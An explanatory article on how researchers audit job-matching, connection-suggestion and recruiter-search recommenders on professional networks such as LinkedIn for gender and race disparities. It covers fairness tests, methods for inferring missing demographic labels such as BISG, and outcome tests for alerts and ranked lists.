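# Auditing job-matching and people-recommendation features on professional networks for group disparities

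## What the features recommend and what counts as a disparity

Professional networks are websites where people publish their work history, keep in touch with colleagues and look for jobs. The largest is LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, put its membership at more than 830 million. Job boards such as Monster, ZipRecruiter and CareerBuilder also collect vacancies and résumés and try to match them. Nobody can read millions of profiles or vacancies, so these companies use recommenders, which are programs that select and rank a few items.

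Researchers inside and outside the companies have tested these recommenders for disparities between protected groups. Members of a protected group share a trait, such as gender, race or age, on which the law forbids discrimination in hiring. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in what a system gives them, whatever its cause. Most of the published work concerns LinkedIn, mainly three of its features.

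### Jobs, connections and recruiter search

Job recommendations go to the person looking for work. LinkedIn shows members vacancies in their feed and on its jobs page, and also sends alerts. InstaJob, which Yu and Saint-Jacques audited while they worked at LinkedIn, notifies a member that an employer has just posted a job that may suit her. She both sees the recommendation and gains from it, because she can be among the first to apply. A member who gets no alert can still find the vacancy by searching, but she loses the head start.

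Connection suggestions are lists of members a user might add to their network. LinkedIn's version, People You May Know, draws on shared connections, profile information and the address books that members import, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. Yu and Saint-Jacques call the person who sees the list the viewer and the people on it the candidates. The viewer gets some useful names, and the candidates get a chance of being invited to connect.

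In LinkedIn's Talent Search, a recruiter types in a job title, some skills and a city, and gets a ranked list of members. According to LinkedIn figures cited by Behzad, Devic and colleagues in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, 5.7 million recruiting professionals at 1.1 million companies use the product, and seven people get a job through it every minute. Candidates benefit from ranking high but never see the list, so someone on the ninth page of results has no way of finding out. This is one reason individual complaints are a poor guide to how the feature treats groups.

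### One recommendation from start to finish

When a recruiter in New York searches for an accountant with management experience, carefully scoring every member would take too much computation. The system therefore begins with retrieval, a quick first pass that picks the pool of people it will score. Behzad and colleagues, drawing on LinkedIn's publications, describe how Talent Search uses a search engine to match the query against titles, skills and employment history. Other LinkedIn products also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to profiles so that good matches end up close together. Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, describe one such product, which recommends profiles to and from paying subscribers. It filters members by location, industry, seniority and language, retrieves about 100 by embedding, and shows four.

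Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that no later stage, however accurate, can recover a qualified candidate whom retrieval missed. So if retrieval has already dropped half of the qualified women, an audit that compares the top of the list with the retrieved pool will not reveal it.

Next comes the score. A recommender has an objective, the quantity that its builders train it to predict and maximise, and the score is its prediction of that quantity for one candidate. For the version of InstaJob that Yu and Saint-Jacques audited, the objective was

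$$Y = \alpha \cdot 1(\text{applied, no recruiter attention}) + 1(\text{applied, recruiter attention})$$

where each $1(\cdot)$ equals one if the event happens after the alert and zero otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that LinkedIn keeps secret. Suppose $\alpha$ were 0.2. A member with a 30% chance of applying and hearing nothing, and a 10% chance of applying and getting a recruiter's attention, would score 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.16. Nothing in the formula refers directly to how well she would do the job. Her ability counts only as far as it changes what she and the recruiter do on the site.

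People You May Know and recruiter search are similar. LinkedIn has not published the exact objective of People You May Know, but it combines whether the viewer sends an invitation, whether the candidate accepts, and how much the two interact afterwards. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a similar combination as common practice, with models that learn from members' past behaviour. In *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*, Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018) wanted recruiter search to find mutual interest, where the recruiter writes to the candidate and the candidate answers positively. They would have preferred to predict job offers and acceptances, but those records arrive late or not at all.

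More recent systems also assess fit. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that re-scores the top 250 results of a job or people search. The model predicts how relevant a larger model, applying LinkedIn's relevance policy, would judge each result to be. It also predicts what the searcher will do, such as click, apply, connect or send a message.

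*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) shows how much the choice of objective matters by ranking vacancies for the same job seekers in two ways. When vacancies were ranked by the predicted chance of being hired, the median job seeker had a 6% chance at the top vacancy. That chance fell to 2% when they were ranked by the job seeker's preferences. Both rankings are defensible, and we would learn little about one from an audit of the other.

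For notifications, the system alerts everyone whose score is above a threshold. For ranked lists, it sorts candidates from highest to lowest score, though a company may re-rank the list before anyone sees it, as LinkedIn does in recruiter search to balance men and women. An impression is one appearance of a candidate on a viewer's screen. A candidate far down the list may never get one, because viewers can stop scrolling at any point. Behzad and colleagues add, citing research on web search, that people click more on the top results and trust them more.

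Finally, the recruiter messages someone or doesn't, and the system stores the result as training data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe LinkedIn's labels in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*. For job recommendations, an application is a positive example and a skipped or dismissed job is a negative one. For recruiter messages, a pair with no reply is negative. Shangguan and colleagues match each click with three negatives, starting with profiles that the same viewer saw and passed over.

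Such labels are ambiguous. Zhao and Wei point out that a missing application can mean that the person never saw the job, did not want it, thought they had no chance, or was unsuited to it. Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits the previous system's selection bias, and they leave the remedy, deliberately sampling beyond what that system favoured, to future versions. Until then, a group that received few impressions under the old system will supply few positive examples for training the new one.

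### How a gap arises when gender is not an input

A recommender that never receives a person's gender can still treat men and women differently. John Jersin, a former vice president of product management at LinkedIn, explained how in MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021). LinkedIn's matching algorithms left out name, age, gender and race, but they used behaviour and ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a position or respond to a recruiter. Jersin's team found that men and women behaved differently on the site. Men were more likely to apply for jobs that asked for more experience than they had, while women tended to apply where they met the requirements. Men also listed more skills in which they were less proficient, and engaged more aggressively with recruiters. As a result, the system referred more men than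 women for open roles.

For example, a man and a woman may be accountants with the same experience. This month he applied for eleven jobs, several of them above his level, and he answers recruiters within a day. She applied only for the two jobs that fit her experience. A model that predicts applications and replies will score him higher, especially for senior jobs, even if it has no data on gender. He then gets more alerts and applies for more jobs, and the next model is trained on those applications. If men behave like him more often than women do, men's scores will be higher on average.

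The model may be right that he is more likely to apply, in which case better data or a more accurate model would not close the gap. The gap then comes from ranking people by willingness to act, and only changing the objective or correcting the results afterwards will remove it. Models can also be wrong about a group, and more accurate prediction does fix that. Yu and Saint-Jacques give the example of training data that come mostly from the majority, whose patterns may not hold for anyone else.

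Jersin's account is limited evidence because the article gives no figures for the size of the gap, and the statements about men and women are generalisations about averages. But the account is plausible, because Yu and Saint-Jacques also refer to research in which women were more likely to hold back from applying than similarly qualified men, and LinkedIn does use behavioural inputs. According to a profiling report that Microsoft wrote under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, valid as of January 2024, LinkedIn computes a job-seeker score partly from how many jobs a member viewed, clicked on and applied to in the past week. LinkedIn uses that score in job recommendations, People You May Know and the display of candidates to recruiters.

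The same document casts some doubt on whether LinkedIn's systems are blind to gender. LinkedIn infers members' likely age and gender from their profiles, and Microsoft lists "personal characteristic inferences" among the inputs to People You May Know without specifying which ones. Jersin's assurance concerned only job matching, so outsiders cannot tell whether connection suggestions use inferred gender.

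### Three questions about one list

Auditors have asked three different things about lists like these.

- Is each group present near the top in proportion to its share of the pool? This is a representation test.
- Do people from different groups who got the same score go on to do equally well? Economists call this an outcome test, and it needs the platform's own records.
- Does the result change if one changes only the trait? Auditors usually try this with matched profiles, invented people who are identical except for, say, gender.

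Suppose that the search for an accountant retrieves ten people, five women and five men, and that the score is the predicted chance of a reply to the recruiter's message. The scores and places come out like this:

| Score | Men | Women | Places in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 5 to 7 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 8 to 10 |

Women are half of the pool but one of the top four. A proportional list would have two, so this one fails the first question. The target depends on the pool, so if the pool were 20% women, the target would be 20%. MIT Technology Review corrected its article on this point, since LinkedIn's fix aims for a representative mix rather than an even one. A single list is weak evidence, though. Four people drawn at random from these ten would include at most one woman about 26% of the time, so an auditor needs many lists before concluding anything from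 the shortfall.

Answering the second question also takes many lists. Suppose 100 searches with this same pattern return 300 men and 100 women with a score of 0.6, and 180 of the men and 60 of the women reply, which is 60% of each group. If men and women also reply at equal rates at scores of 0.4 and 0.2, then equal scores mean equal results for both groups, and the list passes.

For the third, we change the recorded gender and first name of a woman in fifth place and leave her history on the site unchanged. The model uses neither gender nor first name, so her score stays at 0.4, she stays fifth, and the list passes again.

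The same list therefore shows a disparity by one test and none by two others, and arithmetic can't settle which test should count. Yu and Saint-Jacques prefer the second question. They argue that unequal shares alone prove little, because the auditor rarely knows how qualifications are distributed. For example, an employer who hires mostly men may be choosing fairly from applicants among whom more men have the necessary skill. But by "qualified" they mean likely to produce the outcome that the algorithm is built to predict, and they leave the fairness of that objective outside the scope of their paper. In the example of the list, all ten people might be equally good accountants, and the men are ahead because they answer messages.

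A ranking cannot always pass every test at once. Suppose LinkedIn re-ranks the ten so that two women are in the top four, and the second woman, with a score of 0.4, displaces a man with 0.6. If her recorded gender were changed to male, she would drop out of the top four again. The new list therefore passes the first test but fails the third.

Companies sometimes also report accuracy by group, which answers none of the three questions. Liu and colleagues found that their models were similarly accurate for men and women, measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Subtracting 0.2 from every woman's score in the table would not change the order among the women, so the AUC for women would stay the same, but the one woman in the top four would then tie with a man for fourth place.

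A disparity on any of these measures is a numerical difference between groups. Calling it discrimination requires a legal or moral judgment that the difference is wrongful, which may depend on intent, on whether the employer had a good reason for the criterion, and on which law applies. It is unclear which law applies to ranked lists. Behzad and colleagues, who write mainly about the United States, note that it remains uncertain how hiring law applies to digital recruiting systems.

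## Assigning people to groups when labels are missing

To report that only one of the top four accountants is a woman, an auditor must know which of the ten accountants are women. A group label records which group a person belongs to, whether declared or inferred. Representation tests and outcome tests need a label for everyone they count. Tests with matched profiles avoid this problem because the auditor invents the people and chooses their gender. For real members, someone has to ask them which group they belong to, look it up or guess.

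### Why the labels are missing

LinkedIn asks members for their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, but only about 6% of its US members have declared it, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* by Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), who work at LinkedIn. Senior people also seem to fill in the survey more often. Among respondents, 34.6% of white and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles, compared with 23.3% and 21.9% in a random sample of US members whose race the researchers estimated. The two samples are not strictly comparable.

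LinkedIn tried to remove this selection bias statistically. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe the current version of LinkedIn's method in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. They found that the corrected figures showed the direction of a gap correctly but gave unreliable estimates of its size.

Many platforms never ask users for demographic information. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, attribute this to concerns about privacy and misuse. Sometimes the law prevents collection. US lenders outside the mortgage business generally may not collect customers' demographic information, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimates race from public data when it checks them for discrimination, as described in its *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified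 race and ethnicity*. Privacy rules encourage platforms to hold as little sensitive data as possible, and under European law even a guess about someone's race may count as personal data that requires consent.

This caution is reasonable because a table of every member's race could leak, or the company could later use it for something else. Osoba and colleagues point out that either would most harm the people the audit is meant to protect.

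### First names, photographs and voter rolls

Behzad and colleagues, the outside auditors of Talent Search, collected about 26,000 candidates without labels. For gender, they looked up each first name in the US Social Security Administration's name data and assigned the gender more common among people with that name. If 70% of the Jordans in the data are male, this method labels every Jordan male. They sent names missing from the data to two commercial services, and 600 people (2.3%) remained unlabelled.

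To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers labelled 5,700 candidates by hand, using full names and any profile pictures. The two sets of labels matched 95% of the time. Both methods are guesses, though, and could mislabel the same person, such as a woman named Jordan with no profile picture. Such mistakes partly cancel in group totals, which is one reason name-based software is more accurate for totals than for individuals. *What's in a Name?*, a post about a study of such tools, also makes this point.

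Race was much harder to infer. Behzad and colleagues did not have candidates' locations, so they used a program that guesses from first and last names alone whether someone is Asian, Hispanic, non-Hispanic Black or non-Hispanic white. On 400 people whom they also labelled by hand, the program agreed with the annotators 65.5% of the time on average. They then merged the Asian, Hispanic and non-Hispanic Black groups into one, which raised the agreement to 72%.

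The annotators also made mistakes. They agreed with each other on 82% of people when there were four groups and 88% when there were two. When two annotators disagree about a two-way choice, one of them must be wrong. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator was wrong about 6% of the time, and the program was wrong about 25% of the time rather than 28%. If they tended to make the same mistakes, we cannot calculate the program's error rate from these figures.

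Hand labelling also measures perceived race, which may differ from how people describe themselves. Airbnb has people label its users' perceived race from names and photographs. Perceived race is arguably the right measure for studying hosts who turn guests away after seeing a photograph. It is less suitable for testing whether a model trained on members' behaviour disadvantages Black members, because their behaviour does not depend on how an annotator perceives their race.

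Voter files provide the most accurate race labels, because a few US states, including Florida and North Carolina, publish files that include voters' self-reported race. Researchers who audit advertising can build an audience directly from these files. The files are less useful for auditing search results, because the auditor would have to find each candidate in them. Many candidates would be missing because they live in other states or aren't registered, and common names would match several people.

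### Surname plus place of residence

The usual method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two Census tables, one with the racial make-up of people who share a surname and the other with the number of people of each race in an area, usually a ZIP code. The output is a probability for each of six categories: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiple races.

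$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Here $\Pr(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to race $r$, and $\Pr(g \mid r)$ is the share of all Americans of race $r$ who live in area $g$. Take a member whose surname is Johnson, with invented round numbers and three categories instead of six:

| | White | Black | Everyone else |
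|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Johnsons | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Of 10,000 Americans in the group, number living in this ZIP code | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Product of the two | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability (product divided by 3.50) | 17% | 80% | 3% |

On the surname alone, this Johnson is most likely white. The neighbourhood turns the estimate round.

Location can far outweigh the name in these estimates. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give examples with invented people, in which a Johnson with a Puerto Rican ZIP code has an estimated 89% probability of being Hispanic and a Washington in the same ZIP code has just over 90%.

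The formula treats surname and place as unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue. Badrinarayanan and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in Los Angeles's Koreatown than elsewhere. LinkedIn's version relies on 2010 Census tables, which may be why researchers have found that BISG does worse for younger people. The six categories are also crude. People of Middle Eastern descent had no category of their own until the US government revised its standard in 2024, and federal agencies have until 2029 to adopt the change.

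Newer methods may help outside auditors. *ℓBISG* (2026) uses lists of names typical of a group and extends them to unlisted names by comparing embeddings. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that language models, given voters' names, beat BISG at recovering self-reported race in Florida and North Carolina. They also beat it in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files are not posted publicly, so the models had probably not just memorised the answers. The main samples had equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so accuracy could differ on an ordinary list of job candidates.

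### How LinkedIn estimates race without storing it

LinkedIn's researchers decided that the company should never assign a race to any member. This ruled out inferring race from the groups and causes that members had joined. It also ruled out keeping a permanent table of survey answers with some deliberately falsified for privacy, because the false labels would stay attached to real people.

The Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation method splits the work between a testing team, which handles race data, and a product team, which holds the scores and outcomes of the system under test.

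1. The testing team takes the survey answers and randomly changes 5.26% of them. Nobody who later sees a record can be sure that it shows what the member wrote.
2. The team adds BISG probabilities and lowers any probability above 0.825, spreading the difference over the other categories. Without this step, a probability of 100% would reveal who had answered the survey.
3. The team encrypts the member numbers and the probabilities, sends them to the product team, and deletes its readable copy.
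4. The product team encrypts the member numbers a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table, with member numbers and results encrypted.
5. The testing team adds its own encryption to the product team's member numbers. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so each member now has the same code in both tables. The team joins the tables on the codes and then deletes the codes.
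6. The testing team decrypts the probabilities, which it can no longer trace to anyone, and uses them to add up the product team's results. Those results stay encrypted throughout, because the scheme allows addition, and multiplication by a known number, on encrypted values.
7. The product team decrypts only the totals. Both teams delete the member-level data and the keys.

The totals give a weighted average for each group $j$:

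$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i \Pr(R_i = j)\, v_i}{\sum_i \Pr(R_i = j)}$$

where $R_i$ is the race of member $i$ and $v_i$ is the result in question, such as whether the system wrongly flagged that member. The Johnson in the example counts as 0.8 of a person in the Black average and 0.17 of a person in the white one.

Even with encryption, a team could run a test twice, with and without one person, and compare the totals to learn about that person. LinkedIn therefore requires approval for each measurement and a minimum number of records. Members can also opt out.

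The random changes in step 1 matter most for the smallest groups. Each false answer is equally likely to be any of the other five categories, so about 1% of respondents are wrongly added to any given category. If 0.5% of respondents were Native American, about two in three of the survey records marked Native American would belong to people from other groups. In 2024, Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed a correction for this noise as future work.

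The company now uses the method in production, and Osoba and colleagues have published results for two ranking systems. For the system that ranks members, they compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no sign, in the top six places, that either group ranked higher or lower than later outcomes justified. The other system recommends items, apparently jobs, to members, and its rankings were not significantly better for any of the six racial categories than for the others.

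These results are only mildly reassuring. LinkedIn counts a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap, which for two equally precise estimates requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test would. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the BISG estimates. In the second test, every group's ranking quality fell below 80% of the figure for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this probably happened because local privacy laws required them to exclude members in some states, which would mean the tested members were not typical.

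### What wrong labels do to a measured gap

Suppose a pool has equal numbers of men and women, and recruiters write to 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The auditor gets 5% of the labels wrong, at random. Of the people labelled as women, 95% are women and 5% are men, so their measured contact rate is 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 50 = 40.5%. The rate for people labelled as men is 49.5%, so the true gap of 10 points appears as 9. If 28% of the labels are wrong, the rates are 42.8% and 47.2%, and the gap appears as 4.4 points. Under these assumptions, an error rate of $e$ multiplies the gap by $1 - 2e$.

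The LinkedIn audit would have these two error rates for gender and for two-way race labels if the program were wrong every time it disagreed with the annotators. Its gender figures therefore understate gaps only slightly, but its race figures could miss a real disparity, because a gap of 4.4 points takes about five times as many people to detect as one of 10. An auditor who knows the error rate can divide the measured gap by $1 - 2e$ to recover the true gap, but the division also magnifies chance differences.

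Labelling errors distort measured disparities more when one group is small. In a pool of 900 male and 100 female engineers, a 5% error rate mislabels 45 men as women and 5 women as men. Nearly a third of the 140 people labelled as women are then men, and a true 10-point gap is measured as 6.7 points. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022), Zhu and colleagues show that the error in a measured disparity grows with the true disparity and with the error rate of the labels. They advise trusting such estimates only when the labels are accurate and the true disparity is small.

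This assumes that labelling mistakes are random. Mistakes that are correlated with the outcome can create a gap when there is none. For example, an audit might cover 100 Black and 100 white candidates, with half of each group holding a degree from a famous university. The first page of results shows 60% of those graduates and 40% of the other candidates, regardless of race, so both groups have a rate of 50%. If the labelling program labels 30 of the 50 Black candidates with famous degrees as white, perhaps because their names are common among white people, and labels everyone else correctly, the rate falls to 45.7% for people labelled Black and rises to 52.3% for people labelled white. The auditor then reports a false gap of 6.6 percentage points.

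*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) cites work by Argyle and Barber, who found that the mistakes made by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) vary with people's demographic and socioeconomic characteristics.

The measured gap also depends on how the auditor uses the probabilities. An auditor can give everyone above a cut-off a definite label, or weight people by their probabilities, as LinkedIn does. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), Chen and colleagues analysed both methods on US mortgage data, with borrowers' location as the only clue to race. The gap estimated from definite labels varied greatly with the cut-off, and earlier studies with BISG had found that such labels overstate gaps. Weighting understated the gap because it averages away differences in approval rates between Black and white applicants in the same place.

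The understatement can be large even if every probability is correct. If half of the members have an 80% chance of being Black, the other half have a 20% chance, and the outcome depends only on race, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6 with definite labels and 3.6 with weighting. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that vague probabilities pull measured gaps towards zero, another reason for caution about LinkedIn's two clean results.

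In a paired-ad audit, the auditor shows two ads to the same audience at the same time and compares who sees each one. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor must know or guess people's race when assembling the audience. Imana and colleagues proved that guessed labels produce no false difference on average if the platform favours neither group, and always make the difference look smaller if it favours one.

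One study took error rates from 100,000 North Carolina voters, assigning a race to anyone whose BISG probability for it passed 0.5. It found that 47% of the people labelled Black were white, and 14% of those labelled white were Black. Suppose a platform's target audience for a job ad is half Black and half white, and the platform shows the ad to 13% fewer Black users and 13% more white users than it should. With true labels, Black users would make up 43.5% of the viewers, a shortfall of 6.5 points. With the North Carolina error rates, the study's model gives a measured shortfall of about 2.2 points.

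One remedy is to estimate the error rates on a voter file, use them to work out how many of the people who saw each ad were Black or white, and run the significance test on the corrected numbers. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the corrected test detected bias that the uncorrected test missed. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 reduced the 47% figure to 38% but left fewer usable people.

I would be more cautious about the remedy than about the proof.

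The correction accounts for the expected error rate but not for how far the actual errors may stray from it. It can therefore magnify chance differences along with real ones, and the test may indicate bias where there is none. The proof also assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, not to the information used to guess it. If ad delivery depended on ZIP code, which BISG also uses, guessed labels could exaggerate the difference.

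### Groups that names do not reveal

Names and addresses carry little or no information about several protected groups. LinkedIn infers members' ages from their graduation dates, according to Imana and colleagues, but has not disclosed the details. A nurse who qualified at 45 would look about twenty years too young, and the method cannot estimate the age of a member who leaves the date out.

Disability is even harder to infer because most disabilities do not show in a name, a photograph or a list of past jobs. Auditors have to rely on people declaring a disability, and those who fear discrimination have good reason not to.

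Behzad and colleagues treated gender as binary and acknowledged that this leaves people out. A lookup that returns only "male" or "female" mislabels every non-binary candidate, however accurate it is for men and women, so the audit cannot show whether non-binary candidates rank lower than others.

Race and ethnicity are harder to label outside the United States. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) needs a detailed census and a set of categories that most people recognise. Osoba and colleagues doubt that the European Union has either, because the distinctions that matter there vary by country and include migration status, religion, and Roma or African descent.

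## Tests on the platform's own logs

The outcome test requires the platform's log of scores, impressions and what users did next, so LinkedIn's researchers can run it but outsiders cannot. Yu and Saint-Jacques ran it on InstaJob and People You May Know. They looked only at gender, because LinkedIn had too little data on members' other characteristics.

### Becker's test and the trouble with averages

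The reasoning goes back to *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), by the economist Gary Becker. An employer who dislikes women will still hire a woman who is good enough to make up for his dislike, so he holds women to a higher standard. An auditor cannot see that standard and rarely knows everything the employer knows about the applicants, but she can see how well the people he hired perform. If the women who barely qualified do better work than the men who barely qualified, the women faced the higher standard.

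Yu and Saint-Jacques applied this to algorithms. They assume that equally qualified people do equally well on average, so the auditor can compare results without collecting and weighing every qualification.

The comparison has to be between people at the bar. In one of their examples, an employer hires everyone whose chance of succeeding in the job is at least 0.6, whether they belong to group O or group X:

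| Chance of success | Hired from group O | Hired from group X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Group X has the higher average because it has more people well above the bar. An auditor who compared averages would wrongly conclude that X's members had to clear a higher bar. If X's hires numbered three, four and five at the three levels, its average would be 0.83, even though the employer's rule had not changed. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

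Equal averages don't rule out bias either. In another example, an algorithm scores everyone in group X 0.2 too low, so X's members need a true chance of 0.8 to be hired, while O's need only 0.6. X has three hires at 0.8 and three at 1.0. O has one at 0.6, one at 0.8 and four at 1.0. Both groups' hires average 0.9 despite the bias.

### What the test requires of alerts and of lists

InstaJob sends the same alert to everyone whose score is above a threshold, so the people to compare are those who only just cleared it. For any two groups $g_1$ and $g_2$, the outcome test requires

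$$E[Y \mid s = \bar{S},\ g_1] = E[Y \mid s = \bar{S},\ g_2]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome that the score predicts, $s$ is the score, $\bar{S}$ is the threshold and $E$ stands for the average. In a ranked list, every place is a different opportunity, and a slightly higher score can move someone up a place. The equation must therefore hold at every score. LinkedIn's researchers call this condition predictive parity.

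When two groups with the same score get replies at different rates, the system has disadvantaged the group with the higher rate, though this is easy to get backwards. If women with a score of 0.4 get a reply 50% of the time and men with the same score get one 40% of the time, the women should have had higher scores and higher places in the list.

Few people have a score exactly at the threshold. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore split the scores of everyone who got an alert into ten equal bands and tested the lowest band. Scores still vary a little within a band, so they fitted a regression:

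$$Y_i = a + \beta_1\,\text{male}_i + \beta_2\,\text{unknown}_i + \gamma s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\beta_1$ estimates how much better men did than women with the same score, and $\beta_2$ makes the same comparison with women for members whose gender LinkedIn did not know. Wider score bands would include more people, but the scores within each band would differ more.

An algorithm can also pass because no two people from different groups share a score. DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity*, imagine a lender whose algorithm always scores men below one half and women above it. The algorithm passes whatever the true default rates are, because there are no men and women with the same score to compare. They therefore also require that, across groups, people with higher scores have higher average outcomes.

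### Men under-scored in job alerts, women in connection suggestions

The version of InstaJob that Yu and Saint-Jacques audited scored men too low. Men who got alerts had better outcomes than women with similar scores, including in the band just above the alert threshold. Outcomes were measured by applications and recruiter attention, weighted as in InstaJob's objective. By that measure, some men who got no alert were probably better prospects than some women who did.

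Yu and Saint-Jacques then estimated the effect of sending the same number of alerts for each job to the members with the highest corrected predictions. Men and members of unknown gender would have received more alerts and women fewer, and the total outcome would have risen by almost 1%. The gain is small partly because the members whose alerts would change are close to the threshold, where good outcomes are rarest.

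That 1% is a projection, because some members who would have gained an alert had scores below the threshold, and nobody had seen how such members respond to alerts. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated those members' responses by extending the pattern they found just above the threshold.

For People You May Know, they report the opposite. Women did better than men with the same score, so the algorithm under-scored women.

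Yu and Saint-Jacques's account of the correction does not fit their finding that women were under-scored. They write that when they used corrected predictions to re-rank the suggestions viewers had seen, men moved up the list on average while women and people of unknown gender moved down. They call this consistent with the under-scoring of women, but raising scores that were too low should have moved women up. Misreading the sign would explain the mismatch, because a man who drops from third place to fifth has a higher rank number. The chart's caption adds to the confusion by describing differences relative to women, although the regression measures how women did relative to men.

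The safer reading is that women were under-scored, since this finding appears more than once in the main text and LinkedIn's researchers later found the same thing in a related feature, People Also Viewed. This is not certain, and the paper's charts can't settle it because their vertical axes have no values.

If it is right, the two features erred in opposite directions, and a finding about one LinkedIn algorithm is a poor guide to the next, even when the same people audited both. Both audited versions are also out of date. Yu and Saint-Jacques wrote in 2022 that LinkedIn had since built detection and correction of such bias into all its AI systems.

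### What LinkedIn kept secret

LinkedIn reported the direction of each gap but not how many alerts women would have lost or how far men and women would have moved in the connection suggestions. Readers therefore cannot judge whether a gap affected one member in a hundred or one in ten.

The objectives are secret too, which can matter a lot for α, the weight that InstaJob gave to an application that no recruiter noticed. Suppose Anna has a 30% chance of applying without being noticed by a recruiter and a 10% chance of applying and being noticed. Ben's chances are 10% and 14%.

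| Weight $\alpha$ | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.115 | 0.145 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Ben ranks above Anna when $\alpha$ is low and below her when it is high. If more women than men resemble Anna, raising $\alpha$ would send more alerts to women. Predictions could be perfect at every value of $\alpha$, so all three rows would pass the outcome test, which would not help in choosing between them.

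A biased score is also harder to repair when the objective has several parts. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can still be wrong after each prediction is corrected separately, because one prediction may carry information about another. They instead correct each prediction using all the scores together with the person's group. The sum then satisfies predictive parity whatever the weights, so a company could change $\alpha$ without creating a new gap. The method needs much more data as the number of parts grows.

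### Swapping neighbours in a list

Engineers inside a platform often cannot reconstruct what information an algorithm had about each candidate, because for privacy reasons the company may not keep all the user data. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) presents a test that needs only each candidate's rank, group and outcome.

Suppose an auditor collects all the lists in which a man is third and a woman is fourth. The men in third place get replies 25% of the time and the women in fourth place 30%. If the platform had swapped the two in every one of these lists, it would have had better candidates higher up. A ranker that cared only about outcomes would not have passed up that improvement, so something about gender must have distorted the order. Formally, for any place $a$ above a place $b$, and any pattern $g$ of groups down the list, an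 unbiased ranker must satisfy

$$E[Y_a - Y_b \mid G = g] \ge 0$$

Checking neighbouring places is enough, because if third place beats fourth and fourth beats fifth, third also beats fifth. Roth and his co-authors also proved that an auditor can learn nothing more from data on ranks, groups and outcomes, because whenever the inequalities hold, some unbiased ranker could have produced the same data.

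A list of 30 men and women can have more than a billion gender patterns, so the researchers recorded the genders of only the two neighbours.

InstaJob provided a case with a known answer for checking the method. It gives every candidate a score but produces no ranked list, so the researchers sorted the top 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs by score, then applied the method using only the order. In all ten pairs of neighbouring places, when a woman was directly above a man, the man did better on average. Eight of the ten differences were individually significant, and a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the ranking was unbiased (p < 0.01). When a man was directly above a woman, the man also did better, as expected. The scores, which the test had not used, also indicated that men were under-scored.

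This is good evidence that the test can find a real gap, but InstaJob was an easier case in one respect, because its members never saw a list. In a list, people at the top get more clicks simply because they are at the top. Suppose that being one place higher raises anyone's reply rate by a quarter. If a woman in third place gets replies 33% of the time and the man below her 30%, he would have had 1.25 × 30 = 37.5% in her place, so he should rank above her despite his lower observed rate. An auditor who knows the size of this effect can adjust for it, but measuring it usually takes an experiment that shuffles the order. The InstaJob check did not test that adjustment.

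The method can also miss a small bias. Suppose that, among pairs with a man ranked above a woman, the man is better by 10 points in half, and in the other half the woman is better by 2 points but the algorithm scored her too low. The men are better by 4 points on average, so the ranking passes the test. Comparing people with equal scores would be more sensitive, because the women would do 2 points better than their scores. Roth and his co-authors expect the problem to shrink when many candidates compete for each list, because neighbours are then nearly equal.

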